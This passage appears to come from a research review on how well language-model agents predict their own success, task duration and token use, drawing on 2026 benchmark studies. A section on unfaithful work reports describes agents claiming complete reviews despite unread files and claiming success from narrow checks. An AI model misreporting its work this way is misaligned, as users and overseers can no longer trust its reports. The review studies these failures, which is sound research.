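|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Using search made the model more confident in its mistakes, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to search returning noisy material, some of which will seem to support almost any answer. Code gives definite feedback, and a crash or an impossible number is hard to mistake for evidence that the answer is right.

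The contrast is suggestive, but the experiment changed the tool and the subject together, so it can't fully separate their effects. Without a tool, the model was already 97% confident in its wrong mathematics answers, so code could hardly have raised its confidence. Telling it to use code also cut its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 12% to 4%, so it may have lost some confidence because it used the tool badly. Even with code, it was still 87% confident in its wrong answers, so it was restrained only by comparison. The pattern also doesn't always hold for larger agents. The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment could run code at every step, but their overconfidence still grew.

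An error message from someone else's software is independent evidence, but a test that the agent wrote itself may contain the same misunderstanding as the code it tests. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build up a program in stages, reports that when the last of its own tests that an agent ran passed, the work passed the hidden tests only 53% of the time. On the same task and stage, attempts that ended with a failing test did almost as well as those that ended with a passing one (48% compared with 53%). When their own tests failed, agents usually dismissed the result.

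Agents also make broad claims based on narrow checks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects inaccurate claims from agents' reports and finds 56 of this kind. In one, the agent told its user that a program should start normally, after a test that hadn't used the program's real services. Agents sometimes misreport their work even when they have the information to report it accurately. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Their transcripts showed the omission, yet most of the final reports on those runs either claimed a complete review or didn't mention it.

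### The newest models as judges of finished code

More capable agents also have trouble judging whether they have succeeded. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 coding requests on real projects. Agents submitted their work on each request when they believed it was complete, and hidden tests checked whether it was. The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of an undetected mistake.

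Submissions have still become more reliable as models have become more capable. Opus 4.8 was right to submit 66% of the time, Opus 5 81% and Opus 5.5 84%. These figures can't show that the newer models are better at noticing their failures, because even a model that declares every piece of work finished will be right more often if its work improves.

A separate experiment tested that ability more directly. Each model reviewed 1,090 pairs of finished solutions, one right and one wrong, both written by the same model for the same request. Reviewers didn't know who had written the code. They judged 53% of the solutions correctly, and guessing would have given 50%. For yes-or-no judgements on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, AUROC equals the share judged correctly:

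$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12\bigl(\text{share of correct code accepted}+\text{share of wrong code rejected}\bigr)$$

The average reviewer had an AUROC of about 0.53, and even the best of the ten didn't exceed 0.58. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct solutions. The other seven, including all the Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The models differed greatly in average confidence, even though they were almost equally bad at telling correct code from incorrect code.

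The result is lower than the AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 that Li and colleagues found at the end of command-line tasks, but the two aren't fairly comparable. Li and colleagues' agents could score well by recognising which tasks were hard. Cuadron and Gupta's pairs remove that advantage, because both solutions answer the same request. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers also mostly judged other models' code, without having done the work themselves. The closest older results come from Kaddour and colleagues, whose models assessed finished fixes with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Those models could also benefit from recognising hard tasks, so the newer models' similar scores on a harder test are no evidence that this kind of judgement has got worse. The scores don't show much improvement either, although models now write far better code.

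## Predicting and tracking how long a task takes

Language model agents mostly overestimate how long their own work will take, whereas people usually underestimate how long theirs will take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. Four had not finished when the study ended. The other 33 had expected to take 34 days on average and took 56. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they gave as their best estimate, and fewer than half by the date they gave when imagining that everything would go as badly as possible. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did (a correlation of 0.77).

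In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while predicting how long a task would take them. The participants mostly described how they would do the task and said little about how long similar tasks had taken them. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the prediction. People who predicted someone else's completion time tended to overestimate it. An agent at the start of a session is in some ways more like someone predicting another person's time, because it usually has no memory of its own earlier runs and most of what it has read about how long work takes concerns people.

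The thesis study also differs from agents' work because students have lectures and weekends, while an agent works without a break. Task length matters too. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes and found that people overestimated the duration of tasks shorter than about two minutes and underestimated that of longer ones.

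### Tasks that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave 68 tasks to two OpenAI models and two small open models. The tasks ranged from printing "hello world" to writing a regular expression engine, and included summaries, logic puzzles and short stories. Each needed a single reply, which typically took 1 to 90 seconds. Before each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would need.

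| Model | Median ratio of forecast to actual time | Correlation of forecast and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The OpenAI models' forecasts were four to seven times too long. Garikaparthi concludes that this is true of models in general, but the open models' forecasts were usually too short and had no clear relationship to the actual times. OLMo3-7B's forecasts were 1.8 times the actual time on easy tasks and 0.4 times on very hard ones. This pattern resembles the hard-easy effect, and an agent that guessed roughly the same time for every task would produce it.

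A model that can't estimate its own speed might still predict correctly which of two tasks will take longer. When Garikaparthi paired tasks at random, models almost always picked the slower one. The study then used 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the harder-looking task took less time. In one, designing a data cache took 9.4 seconds and an easier-looking logic puzzle took 10.1 seconds. GPT-5 was right about only 2 of these 11 pairs (18%), significantly worse than guessing (p = 0.033).

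This suggests that GPT-5 judges how long a task takes by how hard it looks, but the evidence is weak. The other three models scored between 45% and 55%, and if all four models were guessing, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one would do as badly as GPT-5. Some pairs also had nearly equal times, such as 8.3 and 8.4 seconds. And the pairs were chosen because a sensible rule of thumb fails on them.

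Six further tasks, such as building a web page or debugging a project, required several steps and the use of tools. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long. Garikaparthi says agents' estimates on these tasks were off by a factor of five to ten, but GPT-4o's results were more mixed. Its forecasts were 11 and 15 times too long on two tasks that took it about ten seconds. On the other four, they ranged from 0.4 to 2 times the actual time. Those four runs all lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, so a time limit may have ended them.

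### Tasks that take minutes or hours

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents on longer tasks. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The 222 tasks came from 18 benchmarks and included science questions, slide editing, software engineering and training small language models. The agents made forecasts and did the tasks in separate sessions, so a forecast could not influence how long an agent worked.

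| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts too high | Average ratio of forecast to runtime | Typical deviation | Compression exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 (0.97 to 1.29) |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 (0.78 to 0.99) |

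The compression exponents are close to 1, so the agents' forecasts grew roughly in proportion to the time the agents took. They clearly recognised which tasks were long, but some of this is easy, since training a model obviously takes longer than answering a multiple-choice question. An agent could get an exponent near 1 by recognising the type of task, even if it couldn't tell a long coding task from a short one.

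Sol has the worst typical deviation mainly because its forecasts are consistently too long, which a user could correct by dividing each one by three. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, removing each agent's average bias would leave typical deviations of about 2.6 for Sol, 2.8 for Astra and 2.5 for Fable. The agents are therefore about equally good at predicting how long one task will take relative to another.

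Even those corrected errors are too large to be explained by chance, so the agents' forecasts could improve a lot. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight older models attempted each of 500 coding tasks four times. On average, the attempt at a task that used the most tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) used about twice as many as the attempt that used the fewest. If running times vary by a similar amount, even a perfect forecaster would have a typical deviation of about 1.3.

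### Human time and agent time

Models may give long forecasts because they learned about task times from people's project plans and work logs, and repeat those times as their own. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in a preliminary study by changing one phrase in the question. In about 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

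Fable's forecasts for a skilled human were about four times as long as its forecasts for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both forecast slightly shorter times for themselves than for another frontier agent. Rewording that kept the meaning, such as replacing "complete" with "finish", changed the forecasts by about 10% or less. So the agents make some allowance for being faster than humans, but evidently too little, since their forecasts for themselves were still too long.

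How much faster than a person the agents expected to be also depended on the task. On short tasks, both agents expected to take about as long as a person, while on the longest they expected to be roughly ten times faster. In an extreme case, Fable forecast that it would take 8 hours to rebuild LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code, and that a person would take 4,000 hours. On tasks that involved using a desktop computer, both agents expected people to be faster.

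Giving agents more information didn't reliably improve their forecasts. In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol and Claude Opus 5 to forecast how long they would take to rebuild a program. The agents first saw only the task, then also the documentation, and finally had a working copy to experiment with. Their forecasts became no more accurate, and Sol's became longer. Seeing more of the work may make it look bigger, but it gives the agent no information about its own speed.

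### The effect of serving speed

An agent's time forecasts can become less accurate without any change in the model. Suppose an agent forecasts 15 minutes for a task that takes it 6, an overestimate by a factor of 2.5. If its provider moves it to computers that run twice as fast, the task takes 3 minutes and the same forecast is too high by a factor of 5. In Garikaparthi's example, writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer. Some providers also sell the same model at more than one speed.

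The compression exponent isn't affected in this way. Let $s$ be the factor by which every run speeds up, so that the new runtime is $T'=T/s$. If the forecasts stay the same, the fitted line becomes

$$\log\hat T=(\alpha+\beta\log s)+\beta\log T'$$

The intercept rises by $\beta\log s$, but the slope $\beta$ doesn't change. In practice the speed-up is uneven, because faster text generation doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for a test suite or a download.

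Serving speed can change the typical deviation a great deal. Under the same bell-curve assumption, doubling Sol's speed would raise its typical deviation from 3.8 to about 6.4. An agent whose forecasts were too short would appear to improve, at least until the speed-up exceeded its error. A difference in typical deviation between agents served at different speeds may therefore show little about how well either one can forecast.

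Overestimates of task duration shrink when a model takes longer. Garikaparthi ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort. Its median forecast was 8.9 times too long at low effort and 3.8 times too long at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to longer reasoning, which brought the actual times closer to the forecasts, which resembled human completion times.

Qwen3-8B's forecasts were too short, and when it reasoned before answering, the median ratio of forecast to actual time fell further, from 0.78 to 0.59. Reasoning made its replies three to five times longer, so the ratio should have fallen to about 0.2 if the forecasts had not changed. The forecasts therefore seem to have allowed for much of the extra time, although Garikaparthi takes the drop to show that they leave out the time the model's own reasoning takes. The correlation between forecasts and actual times also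 rose, from 0.03 to 0.44.

### Older and newer agents

There is only weak evidence that more capable models forecast task times either better or worse. On the same 68 tasks, forecasts by GPT-5, the stronger model, were further off than GPT-4o's, with a median ratio of 6.1 compared with 3.6. But GPT-5's forecasts correlated more strongly with the actual times.

The comparison between Sol and Astra is also hard to interpret. Astra, the newer model, has a typical deviation of 2.9, compared with Sol's 3.8. But both had a median forecast of 15 minutes, and Astra's median run was 4 minutes longer than Sol's. Much of Astra's improvement seems to come from its runs lasting closer to the 15 minutes that both agents typically predicted.

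Earlier agents had far lower compression exponents. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast their times on the program-rebuilding tasks of ProgramBench, the exponents were 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Both agents guessed about an hour and a half for most of the programs. Opus 4.8's runs averaged 85 minutes, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close. The guess was close for Opus 4.8 mostly by coincidence. On its runs of less than 25 minutes, it overestimated by as much as GPT-5.5 did.

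It would be tempting to conclude that exponents rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9 within a few months. But the newer agents' exponents come from 18 benchmarks and the older agents' from one, and a narrow set of tasks produces a lower exponent even if the forecaster is equally good. Suppose an agent knows exactly how long each task takes it on average, and luck then lengthens or shortens each run. If $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variance of the average log times and $V_{\text{luck}}$ is the variance due to luck, the fitted exponent is about

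$$\beta=\frac{V_{\text{tasks}}}{V_{\text{tasks}}+V_{\text{luck}}}$$

The exponent is 0.9 when the tasks differ widely and $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is nine times $V_{\text{luck}}$, but 0.5 when the tasks are alike and the two variances are equal, even though the agent's knowledge is just as good. With the broader set of tasks, agents also benefit from recognising what kind of task they face, which doesn't help within a single benchmark.

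The method of asking changed too. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 printed their forecasts at the start of the run itself, which might have affected how long they worked. To measure a trend, researchers would need to give old and new agents the same tasks and ask for forecasts in the same way. They would also need to report exponents within each benchmark, where recognising the type of task can't help an agent predict duration.

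### Recalling how long a run took

Agents are much better at estimating how long a finished run took, as long as they can see evidence of the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 23 finished runs from each of their three main agents and asked the agent how long each run had taken, repeating the question with less and less information. The agent's answers were almost exact when it had a tool that reported the elapsed time. Without that tool it still did well, whether it was continuing the original session or reading a transcript of it.

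The transcripts contained many clues about timing, such as test programs' printed run times and the modification times in file listings. Many agents searched their own transcripts for these clues. When the researchers removed the clues, Sol's typical deviation rose from 1.07 to 5.38. Astra's rose about 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to about 2.6.

This is good evidence that the agents rely on written clues, but it probably exaggerates how little they know without them. The researchers removed the agents' hidden reasoning along with the timestamps. Reasoning takes up most of the time on a science question, so removing it leaves a short transcript that makes the task look quick. Ten of the 23 tasks were science questions. Without them, the typical deviations were only 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Astra also gave no number in 29 of its 46 first replies, which is reasonable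 because it had no good way to answer the question. The researchers then asked for its best estimate and scored that.

Even when agents estimate elapsed time well, they may not be relying on a sense of time. In a preliminary study of 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared agents' reports of how long they had taken with a count of the events in the transcript. The count correlated slightly more strongly with the actual time than the reports did, at 0.91 versus 0.86 in Claude Code and 0.52 versus 0.48 in Codex.

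Garikaparthi also asked models to estimate, without any clues, how long they had taken. GPT-4o's estimates averaged 42 seconds for replies that took 8, and GPT-5's averaged 32 seconds for replies that took 19. After its four ten-minute runs with tools, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds or less. It therefore overestimated short runs and underestimated long ones, as people often do. In people this pattern may reflect how they perceive time, but a model that always gave a plausible-sounding number would produce it without perceiving time.

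### Working for a set time

An agent that can't forecast how long a task will take might still be able to work for as long as its user asks. In their largest experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to each of the 222 tasks telling the agent how long to work. They ran each task three times with a different period each time, and the longest was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check a clock at any time.

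| Agent | Typical deviation from own forecast | Typical deviation from requested time | Runs within 5% of requested time | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.86 | 4% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8 | 1.77 | 39% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 | 1.18 | 63% | 12.1 times |

Fable made the best forecasts but was the worst at keeping to a requested time. Astra kept to requested times very closely, but its forecasts were slightly worse than Fable's. Forecasting a duration and keeping to one are evidently separate skills. An agent asked to work for 20 minutes only has to keep checking a clock and stop on time, whereas forecasting a 20-minute task requires knowing how much work the task involves and how fast the agent will do it.

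Fable's results may also reflect its behaviour more than its ability, since it mostly worked until the task was finished and then stopped. It usually ran over when asked to work for the shortest periods. When asked to work for the longest, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It followed requests much better on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where it could always find something else to improve.

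Sometimes Fable checked the time too late. On one chemistry question with a 75-second limit, it reasoned for ten minutes before checking, then started counting from that moment and answered after 15 minutes. That run was in Codex, as part of a test of whether the harness caused the problem. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code changed how closely each followed its instructions, but by far less than the difference between the two models.

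An agent that works for the requested time may not use all of it productively. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified what Astra was doing near the end of 158 runs. In 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to wait out the remaining time. In another 74, it was rechecking earlier work. Astra scored the same with the longest and shortest requested times on 64% of tasks, and higher with the longest on 23%. Stopping early, as Fable did, therefore often doesn't worsen the result, but it makes the agent harder to schedule.

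### Estimating the tokens a task needs

Agents tend to make the opposite error when they predict how many tokens they will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. They showed each model its own run up to a certain step, along with the number of tokens it had used so far and a limit on the total. The model either gave a range for the number of tokens it still needed or predicted that it couldn't finish within the limit. Three sets of tasks had token limits: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Search-R1 (looking up facts) and SWE-bench (coding). A fourth, about managing a warehouse, had limits on money, storage space and simulated time.

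If $R$ is the amount the model really needed and its range runs from $L$ to $H$, the score for a successful run is

$$S=\mathbf 1[L\le R\le H]\cdot\max\!\Bigl(0,\;1-\frac{H-L}{R}\Bigr)$$

A model that needs 1,000 more tokens and predicts 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range scores zero if it misses the true value or is as wide as the true value, so a model can't do well by giving enormous ranges.

At best, about half of the ranges contained the true value, and on most sets of tasks fewer than 40% did. For every model on every set of tasks, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high.

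Models were also slow to predict that they would run out of budget. On failed runs, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Some of this is unavoidable, because any forecaster will look overoptimistic when judged only on failed runs. Still, stopping each run as soon as the model predicted it couldn't finish would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

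Lin and colleagues conclude that this ability is largely separate from the ability to do the task, because the correlation between them was only about 0.35. That figure combines sets of tasks that differ in how hard they are and how predictable their costs are. Within each set, the more successful models usually gave better ranges. Their reported success rates correlate with the share of ranges containing the true value at 0.54 on SWE-bench, 0.75 on Sokoban and 0.85 on Search-R1. Most of this correlation comes from Qwen3-235B, which was the least successful model on all three and gave some of the worst ranges. Among the other four models, the correlation is only about 0.3. These results suggest that very weak models estimate badly, but they provide little evidence about differences among strong ones.

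### Too few tokens and too many minutes

Agents underestimate their remaining tokens but overestimate their time, and these findings seem to conflict. Lin and colleagues mostly asked for estimates partway through a task, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked before it began. This difference may not explain the conflict, because agents also underestimate tokens when asked in advance. Bai and colleagues let eight models inspect each coding project and then predict how many tokens they would use to fix the problem, and all eight usually predicted too few. Lin and colleagues found the same in a pilot study that asked for estimates before the first step.

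The difference is more likely to come from the unit. Let $N$ be the number of tokens an agent writes and $v$ its speed in tokens per second. Ignoring time spent waiting for tools, its runtime is $T=N/v$. If $\hat N$ is its prediction of the number of tokens and $\hat v$ is the speed implied by its two forecasts, then

$$\frac{\hat T}{T}=\frac{\hat N}{N}\cdot\frac{v}{\hat v}$$

Suppose an agent predicts that a task will take 12,000 tokens and 15 minutes, but it writes 24,000 tokens at 80 per second and finishes in five minutes. It predicted half the actual number of tokens and three times the actual duration. Together, the two predictions imply a speed of about 13 tokens per second, a sixth of its real speed. The agent may not have calculated the time from tokens, though. It might have based its guess on what it has read about how long work takes people.

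GPT-5 provides some support for this account, because it erred in both directions. Garikaparthi found that its time forecasts were several times too long, including on tasks with tools, and Bai and colleagues found that it underestimated how many tokens it would use on coding tasks. But task size may also explain the difference, because forecasters often overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. GPT-5 took about a minute on the tasks with tools, and the coding tasks were much larger.

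Tokens are also easy to underestimate because of how providers count them. At every step, an agent's model reads the whole conversation again. If each step adds $k$ tokens, the total read over $n$ steps is

$$k(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If an agent rereads the whole conversation at each of 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens, the finished conversation is 100,000 tokens long but the model has read about 2.55 million. An agent that estimated its reading from the length of the finished conversation would be too low by a factor of about 25. Bai and colleagues found that the underestimates were most severe for the tokens a model reads. Rereading can't fully explain the underestimates, since models also underestimated the tokens they wrote, and Lin and colleagues left out repeated reading on their coding tasks.

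Token forecasts were not very informative about individual tasks either. Bai and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual use. The correlations rose with each new version of Claude Sonnet from 3.7 to 4.5, which is a small sign of improvement with capability. Serving speed can't explain that trend, because it doesn't change how many tokens a task needs. For the same reason, tokens may be a better unit than minutes for comparing old and new agents. None of these experiments asked an agent to forecast both tokens and time before the same run, which would show directly whether it underestimates its speed.

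## How training, prompting and feedback change self-predictions

A language model can become much better at a task without learning to predict when it will fail, because the usual training rewards only the result. In reinforcement learning for mathematics or coding, a model attempts a problem, an automatic check gives a reward of 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model gave it with 99% or 10% confidence. This reward scheme also encourages guessing, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance gets 0.

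This argument shows only that such training doesn't reward forecasting. A model might still learn to forecast as a by-product, or its forecasts might not change, so researchers have to measure the effect.

### What ordinary training does to confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer factual questions from HotpotQA, rewarding only correct answers. They then asked it how confident it was in its answers. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, accuracy barely changed (53% to 54%), but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

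The trained model's calibration error equaled its failure rate on both kinds of questions, and its AUROC was 0.50 on both. A model that always reported 100% confidence would get exactly these scores. Before training, its average confidence was probably about 93%, if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. So the improvement on HotpotQA came from more correct answers, and training removed what little information the model's confidence had given about which answers were correct.

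Instruction tuning, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, has a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU to compare six open models before and after instruction tuning. They tested the tuned models with and without the chat template, the standard format that marks the user's text and the assistant's. They measured confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to the four options.

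| Average of six models | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| After tuning, without chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| After tuning, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the loss in calibration comes from the tuning itself, and a little comes from the chat template. Question difficulty can't explain the loss, because the questions were the same and the tuned models answered more of them correctly. The percentages the models stated were also less well calibrated after tuning.

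In all three model families, however, the larger tuned model had a lower calibration error than the smaller one, for example 0.11 compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1. This may be partly because larger models got more questions right. A new assistant usually differs from its predecessor in both size and training, so comparing the two can't separate these effects.

### Answers presented as the model's own

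Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each tuned model a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct, and repeated this for all four options.

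Models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers measured the probability of the model replying "true", 18 points when it stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" refers to the phrase measure, on which the difference ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8 to 22 points across the three methods. One version said "your answer" and the other "the answer", so position in the conversation may not account for the whole effect.

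The proposed fix is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This reduced calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points on the multiple-choice questions, without any retraining. But three of every four answers shown to the models were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have helped. Open-ended questions are a better test, and the fix reduced the error on them by an average of 6 to 18 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't measure AUROC, so it is less clear whether models also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

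Moving an answer out of the model's own side of the conversation may reduce overconfidence less for agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, separate assessors reviewed finished code this way and were still very overconfident.

### Learning from nine contracts

Feedback on earlier attempts could correct a model's overconfidence. To test this, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row, each for a short Python task. A contract paid $1 if the code passed its tests and cost $1 if it failed. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The researchers kept all the earlier contracts in the conversation and told the model in its instructions that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

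The researchers used equal numbers of tasks that every model in the original line-up could solve and tasks that none could. They arranged the two kinds in sequences of nine and used each of the $2^9=512$ possible orders once. Every model therefore had a true success rate of 50%, which removes the effect of difficulty from comparisons between them. But this design leaves out the tasks on which the models differed, so it mostly tests whether a model recognises general difficulty.

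Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, with an average forecast above 50%. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly by declining more contracts, although their AUROC rose only slightly. Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its contracts by the fifth contract.

Profit can rise in this way without any improvement in discrimination. If a model accepts a share $A_s$ of the solvable contracts and $A_u$ of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

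$$\tfrac12\,(A_s-A_u)$$

Suppose a model gives half of the solvable tasks a 95% chance of success and the other half 85%, and gives half of the unsolvable tasks 85% and the other half 75%. If it accepts everything above 50%, it takes every contract and breaks even. If it accepts only those above 80%, it takes all the solvable tasks and half of the unsolvable ones, and earns 25 cents per contract. Its forecasts and AUROC of 0.875 are the same in both cases.

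More capable models tended to learn more from the results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The models had their reasoning switched off. Some of the difference between them may reflect how closely they followed the instruction to be more cautious after failures.

### Reasonable decisions based on poor forecasts

The models' decisions mostly made sense given their forecasts. If a model estimates an 80% chance of completing a contract, its expected profit by that estimate is 60 cents, so accepting is reasonable. If the true chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average.

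Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions closely followed a threshold, which could change with its winnings. It accepted contracts with forecasts above the threshold and declined those below it. They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If $u(w)$ is the value of having $w$ dollars and $p_T$ is the threshold, a model with a forecast of exactly $p_T$ should be indifferent:

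$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

A threshold of 70%, for example, implies that losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Barkan and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models were approximately rational and that overconfidence was what limited their profits.

The consistent thresholds are good evidence that models use their stated forecasts, or something close to them. The other check, that the models preferred more money to less, adds no evidence, because the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0% and 100%. The apparent risk aversion could also be distrust of the forecasts. A model that has learned that it usually succeeds about 50% of the time when it forecasts 70% would decline at a 70% forecast even if it cared only about average profit.

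### Training models to predict whether they can solve a problem

Direct training improves forecasts much more than feedback within a conversation does. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To label the training questions, they had each model attempt every one five times. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one attempt was correct, but required at least three correct attempts for multiple-choice science questions because a model could guess the right answer.

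The most successful method was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote a short rationale and a decision, then gained a point if the decision matched the label and lost one if it didn't. Training can also change what a model can solve, so the researchers retested each model's abilities afterwards. Models given simpler training, which taught them to output only the label, kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it.

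Yang and colleagues scored the decisions by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible decisions. Each F1 score combines the share of those decisions that were right with the share of questions calling for that decision that received it. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Science, before | Science, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
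| Qwen3 4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Among the Qwen models, the larger ones mostly scored lower after training. This is weak evidence that capability makes self-assessment harder to learn, because larger models can solve more of the questions, and macro-F1 falls when either solvable or unsolvable questions become rare. Suppose a model makes the right decision on 90% of the questions it can solve and 90% of those it can't. Its macro-F1 is 0.90 if the two kinds are equally common, but 0.79 if it can solve nine questions in ten.

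Much of the gain in mathematics also came from recognising types of question. The test mixed easy school problems with much harder competition ones. The researchers shuffled each model's decisions within each source, which preserved only how often it delegated questions from that source. Macro-F1 fell by only 3 to 10 points.

The skill partly carried over to unfamiliar questions. On Omni-MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained 4B model chose to solve 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest, with a macro-F1 of 0.67. Models trained on mathematics or science also did better on programming, where the untrained models tried to solve everything. The best macro-F1 there rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for the 1.7B model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the 4B model.

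Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned about themselves or only about how hard problems are in general. They compared each model's decisions on 722 programming problems with its own success rate and that of an unrelated model, OLMoE. With OLMoE's success rate held constant, decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate. With the model's own success rate held constant, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09. This suggests some self-knowledge, but one other model is a rough measure of general difficulty. Comparing against a group of models, as Moran and Whiting did, would be a harder test.

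### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Another approach adds calibration to the ordinary reward. Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

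The model does best by reporting its confidence honestly, as with the Brier score itself. The first term also rewards it for giving its most likely answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and compared it with the model they had trained for correctness alone. They also tested each model with and without instructions to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which shows how much prompting contributes.

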